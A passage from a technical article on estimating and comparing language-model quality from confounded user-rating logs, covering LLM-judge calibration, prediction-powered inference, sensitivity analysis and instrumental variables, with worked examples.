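The formula doesn't correct biased ratings. If the ratings come from each model's own users, the corrections become 0.72 − 0.525 = +0.195 for A and 0.58 − 0.775 = −0.195 for B. The estimates are then 0.72 and 0.58 again, because the judge's average cancels out and leaves the confounded average from the log. Thumbs-up data are also subject to the selective rating described earlier.

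When ratings are collected at random, the judge only improves precision. Analysts usually multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ, which makes PPI the same calculation as the earlier correction with a cheap signal. If there are many more judge scores than human ratings, each human rating is worth as much as 1 / (1 − ρ²) ratings would be without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each rating worth about 1.7, and advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2. Dorner and colleagues prove that for right-or-wrong scores, this factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

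The gain can be much smaller when users disagree. In the running example, the judge measures detail perfectly, but detail explains only 3% to 4% of the variation in individual ratings, and strictness and chance account for the rest. PPI would therefore reduce the number of ratings needed by only 3% to 4%. The larger reduction in the replay example came from sharing one set of output scores between the models.

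### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, share one calibration across models and test whether it carries over. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect trusted labels for a small sample of one model's outputs, and fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score. The curve can't fall as the score rises. A more flexible version also uses the length of the response.
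2. Generate new outputs from every model, score them with the judge, and average the predicted labels.
3. Audit each model by collecting perhaps 50 to 200 trusted labels for its outputs. If the labels differ from the predictions on average, recalibrate or don't report a value for that model.

They tested this on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena with five policies (model configurations). The base policy was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The others were the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful configuration. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

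With trusted labels for 5% of the prompts, the method ordered 99% of the pairs of policies correctly. It cost $4.05, compared with $55.00 for labelling everything, which is about 14 times as much. The $4.05 excludes the audits. At the prices in the paper, auditing the four other policies with 200 labels each would add about $1.76, and labelling everything would then cost about 9.5 times as much as the method. The ranking task was fairly easy, since four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful policy.

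The next table averages over sample sizes of 500 to 5,000 and label shares of 5% to 100%. The interval figures exclude the unhelpful policy.

| Method | Pairs ranked correctly | 95% intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 90.9% | 0% |
| Calibrated scores, with response length | 94.4% | about 95% |
| Doubly robust, with response length | 94.1% | 99.3% |
| Weighted log, stabilized weights | 47.1% | 99.1% |

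Calibration improved the ranking only slightly but changed the estimated values a lot. Intervals from raw scores never contained the true value because they were narrow and centred on the wrong number. Intervals from calibrated scores reached 95% coverage only with a correction like the second term of PPI and repeated refitting of the calibration curve to account for its uncertainty.

Weighting evaluated each policy using only the base policy's outputs. The raw weights were so uneven that, for the three policies that differed from the base, the *effective sample size* (the equivalent number of equally weighted outputs) was below 1% of the actual number. Stabilizing the weights raised it to between 82% and 95%, but the ranking was still no better than guessing. Stabilizing can't make up for texts missing from the log, and only 19% to 49% of the base policy's outputs were of a kind that these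 three policies typically write. The text probabilities were also unreliable, since the copy of the base policy had a raw effective sample size of 26% when it should have had 100%. The intervals nearly always contained the true value because they were very wide.

Three policies passed the audit. The unhelpful policy failed, with trusted labels that averaged 0.31 below the predictions. It still ranked last, so the prediction error affected its estimated value but not the ranking.

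The trusted labels were scores from GPT-5, not ratings from people, so the experiment shows that a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's average scores. It doesn't test whether the method would recover average user satisfaction, because it has no users with different traits and no self-selection.

With real users, the audit's result depends on who provides the labels. Suppose a calibration based on labels from A's users predicts 0.82 for B, whose true value is 0.70. If B's users provide the audit labels, their average is 0.58 and the audit fails. The judge appears to be at fault, but the failure comes from a difference between users. If A's users rate B's answers for the audit, their average is 0.82 and the audit passes despite the error of 0.12. Only labels from a random sample of the target population would reveal that error.

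### When one calibration doesn't fit both models

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead corrects the judge's scores using its error rates, with the same algebra used earlier to correct a label for strictness with known error rates. In Landesberg and Narayan's comparison on 9,999 Arena votes, this correction had a typical error of 0.061, compared with 0.004 for their own method. But when the calibration data had the wrong share of wins, their method was off by up to 0.14, while the error-rate correction had almost no bias.

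That robustness requires the judge to make the same errors on every model's outputs. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions with known answers. Google's Gemma 3 12B was more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.048. Raw scores from the judge Mistral Large put Gemma behind by 0.127, and correcting both models with shared error rates put it behind by 0.330 (95% interval −0.493 to −0.194). The judge was much worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen. PPI with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, by 0.149, but its interval (0.059 to 0.237) excluded the true lead of 0.048.

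### Who the raters are

Human labels often come from paid annotators, who may differ from a product's users. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) corrects for differences in recorded characteristics, such as age and gender, and in the content people rate. It also accounts for raters who drop out.

Their method asks a judge to rate each output as a person with given characteristics would. These *persona ratings* become an input to a model μ̂ that predicts human ratings. The estimate is

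(average of μ̂ in the target population) + (average of α̂ × (Y − μ̂) among the annotators).

The weight α̂ is larger for kinds of people and content that are rare among the completed ratings but common in the target population. It is zero for missing ratings. Only one of the two models has to be good, as with the doubly robust estimator for logs.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on one synthetic dataset and two based on real conversations. They varied the raters' demographics, the content, the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true average rating. PPI++ tunes the weight that PPI gives the judge's predictions, and RePPI also refits those predictions.

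| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| RePPI | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Doubly robust, weight from two separate models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weight learned directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, is a more relevant test than PRISM because its ratings came from people, whereas GPT-5 produced the "human" ratings in the PRISM test. On DICES, the best method's intervals still missed the true value 14% of the time, nearly three times as often as they should.

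The method assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics rate the same content in the same way, whether they are annotators or users. This assumption fails if annotators are more lenient than users and no recorded characteristic reflects the difference. Both models' estimates are then too high, as with the lenient volunteers in the replay example. A persona can't correct this, because its description contains only recorded information.

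### Random ratings or proxies?

Having a random sample of users rate randomly assigned outputs removes the need for proxies and can also take fewer ratings to reach the same precision. With 1,000 logged ratings and the two valid 80% labels, the proxy correction estimates B's lead to within about ±0.11. About 280 random ratings would give the same precision, or about 170 with a judge whose ρ² is 0.4.

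This advantage holds only if the raters represent the target population and nearly all of them respond, or the analyst can explain who doesn't. Each model also needs its own human ratings, unless an audit with random raters supports a shared calibration. Finally, the ratings must measure the outcome of interest. An annotator who reads a patch for two minutes can't report whether it still worked a month later, and a stranger may not know whether an answer solved the user's problem.

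Proxy correction can be the better choice when only the model's actual users can judge the outcome, or when the question concerns a past period in which nobody ran an experiment. It can also be more precise if the log is very large and the proxies are valid. A million logged ratings with the two 80% labels would estimate B's lead to within about ±0.0035, and matching that precision without a judge would take about 280,000 random ratings. But if an invalid proxy shifts the estimate by 0.067, as in the earlier example where B's users picked up a demanding style, 800 random ratings would usually come closer to the truth than the million logged ones.

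## What can be concluded without valid proxies or an experiment?

Sometimes an analyst has only the log. Jeunen and London point out that its bias depends on the true probabilities with which people chose each model, which nobody recorded. The analyst can still assume a limit on how strongly hidden traits affect the choice, then check which conclusions still hold. The analyst can also look for an event, such as an outage, that changed which model people used for reasons unrelated to their traits.

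### Limiting the trait's effect on choice

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the analyst sets a maximum strength for the hidden confounding and works out every answer that still fits the data. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, study a popular version that Tan introduced in 2006, the *marginal sensitivity model*. Let e(x) be the chance that someone with recorded variables x chooses model A, and e(x, u) the chance once the hidden trait is also known. The assumption is

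1/L ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] / [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ L.

Knowing the trait changes the odds of choosing A by at most a factor of L. Setting L = 1 rules out hidden confounding. If there are several hidden traits, L limits their combined effect.

In the running example, half of all users choose A, so the odds of choosing A are 1 when the trait is ignored. With L = 4, the trait can lower the chance of choosing A to 0.2 or raise it to 0.8, and strictness moves it to exactly these limits.

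A limit on the odds also limits the weights in inverse propensity weighting. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that if the ordinary weight is W = 1/e(x), the true weight lies between 1 + (W − 1)/L and 1 + L(W − 1). Here W is 2, so the limits are 1 + 1/L and 1 + L. The weights of A's users must also average 2, because 500 people represent 1,000.

At L = 4, the weights run from 1.25 to 5. The weights of A's 500 users must average 2, so at most 100 of them can have a weight of 5. A's value is lowest if all 100 are dissatisfied. The 360 satisfied users then have a weight of 1.25 each, and the value is 360 × 1.25 / 1,000 = 0.45. A's value is highest if all 100 are satisfied, which gives (100 × 5 + 260 × 1.25) / 1,000 = 0.825. The same calculation for B, with 290 satisfied users, gives a lowest value of 0.3625 and a highest value of 0.7375.

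| L | Possible chances of choosing A | Value of A | Value of B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.58 | −0.14 |
| 1.2 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.692 to 0.743 | 0.538 to 0.615 | −0.205 to −0.077 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.65 to 0.767 | 0.483 to 0.65 | −0.283 to 0 |
| 2 | 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.435 to 0.685 | −0.355 to +0.105 |
| 4 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.825 | 0.3625 to 0.7375 | −0.463 to +0.288 |
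| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.86 | 0.29 to 0.79 | −0.57 to +0.43 |

At the true strength of 4, either model could be better. The log's ranking is guaranteed only when L is below 1.5. At 1.5, A's lowest possible value and B's highest are both 0.65. This threshold is exact because Dorn and Guo prove that one population can have both the lowest possible value for one option and the highest for the other. In this example, the threshold equals the ratio of the two shares of dissatisfied users, 0.42 / 0.28.

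More ratings don't narrow these ranges, but they do make the estimate of the threshold more precise. With 1,000 ratings, the threshold's 95% confidence interval is about 1.26 to 1.79, so a cautious analyst would trust the log's ranking only if L is below 1.26.

Recorded variables that predict ratings well can narrow the ranges, because the weights must average correctly for each kind of prompt as well as overall. An earlier method by Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya omits this requirement. Dorn and Guo give an example with L = 2 in which the narrowest correct range is ±0.27, while the earlier method's range is at least ±0.27 × √(σ² + 1), where σ² is the variance of the recorded variable. When σ² = 3, the earlier method's range is at least twice as wide as necessary.

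Dorn and Guo's method finds the narrowest possible range in large samples if the analyst can estimate the outcome's quantiles well. Otherwise, the range is wider than necessary. The method's statistical guarantees cover continuous outcomes, so they don't directly apply to thumbs-up data.

### Which values of L are plausible?

We can't determine L from the log, but we can see how strongly the recorded variables affect the choice. Kallus and Zhou describe a benchmark, proposed by Hsu and Small in 2013, that leaves out one recorded variable at a time and measures how much the estimated odds change. In data on hormone therapy, the odds changed by a factor between about 0.8 and 1.2 for most variables. Age, a strong predictor of who took the therapy, was an exception.

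Suppose half of a chatbot's users pay for a subscription, and 55% of subscribers choose model A, compared with 45% of non-subscribers. Knowing whether someone subscribes changes the odds that they choose A by a factor of 1.22. A hidden trait of the same strength couldn't reverse the ranking of the models in the log. But if programmers choose A only 30% of the time, knowing that someone is a programmer changes the odds by a factor of 2.3, and a hidden trait that strong could reverse the ranking.

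This comparison is only an analogy. Companies record what is easy to store, such as country and subscription, but people may choose an assistant mainly because they like how it writes. Even if every recorded variable has a factor of 1.2, unrecorded strictness could have a factor of 4. Several weak traits can also combine into a larger effect. For example, two independent traits with factors of 1.3 could together change the odds by a factor of about 1.7.

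The limit also has to hold for every user. If a few people would never choose A, say because it handles their language badly, no finite L is correct. Kallus and Zhou offer a second version that also limits the average difference between the true weights and the ordinary ones. It suits cases where hidden traits matter a lot for some users and little for most, but the analyst must then justify two numbers.

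### Choosing a model when the ranking is uncertain

Kallus and Zhou use the ranges to choose a policy, a rule for who gets which option. Their method compares each candidate with a baseline, usually current practice, and picks the one that does best against it in the worst case.

With L = 4, an office that uses A would keep it because switching to B could lower satisfaction by 0.46, and an office that uses B would keep it because switching to A could lower satisfaction by 0.29. If the analyst wrongly assumed L = 1.2, they would switch the second office to A and expect a gain of at least 0.077, but satisfaction would actually fall by 0.10.

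Another approach is to pick the option with the highest worst-case value, or lower bound. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) describes such bounds as a basis for decisions. In the running example, the choice of rule matters as much as the choice of L, because A has the higher lower bound at every L and this rule therefore always recommends A, the worse model.

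Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone therapy because it has been studied both observationally and in a trial. The observational study suggested that the therapy reduced heart disease by 40% to 50%, but that treatment was stopped early in the trial because heart disease rose. They learned treatment rules from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was blood pressure, with an artificial bonus for treatment, and they varied the size of the bonus.

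With moderate bonuses, rules that ignored hidden confounding did worse than treating nobody, while the cautious rules did better at some values of L. When the bonus was large enough to make treatment good for almost everyone, the cautious rules treated too few women, and ordinary weighting did better. Because the bonus was artificial, these results test the method and are not evidence about hormone therapy.

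For language models, Frauen and colleagues write that adapting sensitivity analysis to the structure of evaluation "remains largely open".

### Limiting the trait's effect on ratings too

The ranges above are wide partly because they allow the hidden trait to predict ratings perfectly. In the worst case for A at L = 4, all 100 heavily weighted users are dissatisfied, even though 40% of A's strict users are actually satisfied. An analyst who can also bound the trait's effect on ratings can rule out such extremes.

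*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It considers a model tested on labelled texts from one source and then used on texts from another. The analyst can reweight the first set to resemble the second, but only on features that the numerical representation of the text captures. That representation may miss facts about the people who wrote or labelled the texts, and even information that a human reader would see in the texts themselves.

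Lin and colleagues extend a bound that Chernozhukov and colleagues developed for causal effects:

(error from omitted variables)² ≤ ρ² × C_Y² × C_D² × σ² × ν².

The data determine two of these quantities. σ² is the average squared error in predicting the outcome from recorded variables, and ν² is the average squared weight. The other three describe the omitted variables:

- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that they would explain.
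- C_D² is the proportional increase in the average squared weight if the analyst included them.
- ρ is the correlation between the changes they would make to the predictions and to the weights. (The paper defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the bound needs the correlation itself.)

The original causal form of the bound applies directly to B's lead in the running example. Without strictness, σ² is 0.223 and ν² is 4. Strictness would explain 11.5% of the remaining variation in ratings and raise the average squared weight from 4 to 6.25, so C_Y² = 0.115 and C_D² = 0.5625. With ρ = 1, the error is at most 0.24, so B's lead lies between −0.38 and +0.10. This range is narrower than the one for L = 4, and the true lead is at its edge.

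The log's ranking holds if the product ρC_YC_D is below about 0.15, but for strictness the product is about 0.25. As with L, an analyst who doesn't observe the trait has to choose these numbers from outside knowledge or benchmarks.

Lin and colleagues measure the strength of omitted variables in two ways. One is a benchmark that tests how much the predictions and weights change when the analyst uses a richer representation of the text or removes features from the current one. The other requires labels from the second source, and the analyst raises ρC_YC_D until the worst-case estimate matches the model's actual performance on that source.

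They tried the second way with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions of it. One changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the logic of the solution. Ordinary doubly robust estimates were too optimistic for both altered versions, more so for the one with changed logic, where omitted variables also appeared much stronger.

The worst-case estimates reached the true performance at some strength, but a bound that keeps widening eventually will. This experiment therefore doesn't show that an analyst without labels could have picked the right strength.

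The results also depended on which of six text models and word lists supplied the representation. GPT-4.1 gave the lowest upper limit on omitted-variable strength for the problems with changed logic. Most of the others gave an average squared weight close to 1, so their representations barely distinguished the two sets. The word list Empath gave a large negative value, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that overlap may have failed badly.

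Three further experiments trained small models to do well in the worst case:

- *Amazon reviews.* The models learned from reviews of musical instruments and were tested on office products. Lin and colleagues built the outcome from ten known text features and hid a random selection of them in each of 100 runs. The advantage over doubly robust training grew as the hidden features became more important.
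- *EmoBank.* The task was to predict how positive a sentence seems to readers. The two sets differed in how positive the writers had meant to be. Performance was best at ρC_YC_D of about 0.8.
- *Hate speech.* The models learned from Reddit comments and were tested on comments from Gab, another social media site. Performance was best at about 0.06.

In the last two, assuming too much hidden variation made the models worse. The best strengths differ by a factor of 13, so an analyst can't reuse a value from one dataset on another.

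None of these datasets involves people choosing a language model. In principle, a chat log fits the same framework if A's users are the first source and the whole population is the second. But comparing models requires doing this for each one, and the errors can go in opposite directions, as in the running example (+0.12 for A and −0.12 for B). Measuring the strength by the second method would also require ratings of A from a random sample of the population, and those ratings would already give A's value without the bound.

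### Outages, default changes and staggered releases

An *instrumental variable* avoids guessing how strong the hidden trait is. It is something that changes which model people use but has no other connection to their ratings. Take the earlier lottery that sets each person's default model. It has to meet four conditions:

- *Relevance.* The default changes how many people use B.
- *Independence.* The default is unrelated to users' hidden traits, which a fair lottery ensures.
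- *No direct effect.* The default affects ratings only by changing which model people use.
- *No contrary users.* Nobody chooses A because B is the default, or the reverse.

In the earlier numbers, 65% of people use B if it is their default and 35% if A is. Average satisfaction is 0.665 in the first group and 0.635 in the second. Making B the default therefore raises satisfaction by 0.03 and moves 30% of people to B, so B's advantage for those people is

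(0.665 − 0.635) / (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.10.

This is the true lead, and the calculation doesn't use any information about how strict users are. It counts every user in the group the lottery assigned them to, including those who overrode the default.

Dividing by 0.30 makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 ratings, the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.20, and matching the precision of random assignment would take about 11 times as many ratings. Dividing also magnifies any direct effect of the default on satisfaction. If having B as the default annoyed people enough to lower their satisfaction by 0.03 whichever model they used, B's estimated lead would fall to zero.

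The result describes only people whose choice depends on the default. In the example, they are 30% of strict users and 30% of lenient users, and B is better by 0.10 for both, so the result holds for everyone. Now suppose B is better by 0.40 for strict users and worse by 0.20 for lenient ones, which still gives an average lead of 0.10. If the default changes the choice of 10% of strict users and 50% of lenient ones, the estimate is

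(0.05 × 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.20) / 0.30 = −0.10.

That is correct for people who follow the default, but it gives the wrong ranking for the whole population. Extending it to everyone requires an assumption about people whose choice the default didn't change.

Events outside the company's control are less reliable than a lottery. If A goes down for an afternoon, some of its users will try B, but the result would apply only to A's users who are willing to switch. In the earlier example where everyone has a favourite, moving A's users to B lowers their satisfaction by 0.24, even though both models have an average value of 0.70. An outage can also affect ratings directly by irritating people or slowing B's servers. Users who wait for A to return leave no rating that afternoon, so the groups may no longer be comparable.

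When an employer changes the default model, the change applies to many people at once, but the employer may have made it because staff were unhappy or their tasks had changed. Comparing ratings before and after would then mix the effect of the model with the effect of whatever prompted the switch. Even without such a prompt, users may have become stricter over time, as Chatbot Arena's voters did.

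A staggered release is more promising if the company gives accounts access to B in a random order. The analyst can then compare accounts with and without access in the same week, which removes the effect of the date. If nobody can use B without access, the result applies to people who adopt B once they have access. The comparison is less reliable if the company starts with its most enthusiastic customers, because enthusiasm may affect both access and ratings.

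An analyst can use the log to confirm that an instrument changes model choice, but can't fully verify the other conditions. A partial check is to compare how the groups behaved before the event. For example, if users with early access had already rated other apps more generously, the release order probably wasn't random.

Work on instruments for language models has so far mostly addressed training. Frauen and colleagues cite a framework by Xia and colleagues (2024) that uses instrumental variables to remove confounding while training a model to follow human preferences. Loghmani's correction, also for training, uses an instrument to estimate the effect of a recorded confounder. Neither uses an instrument to compare assistants that people chose for themselves.
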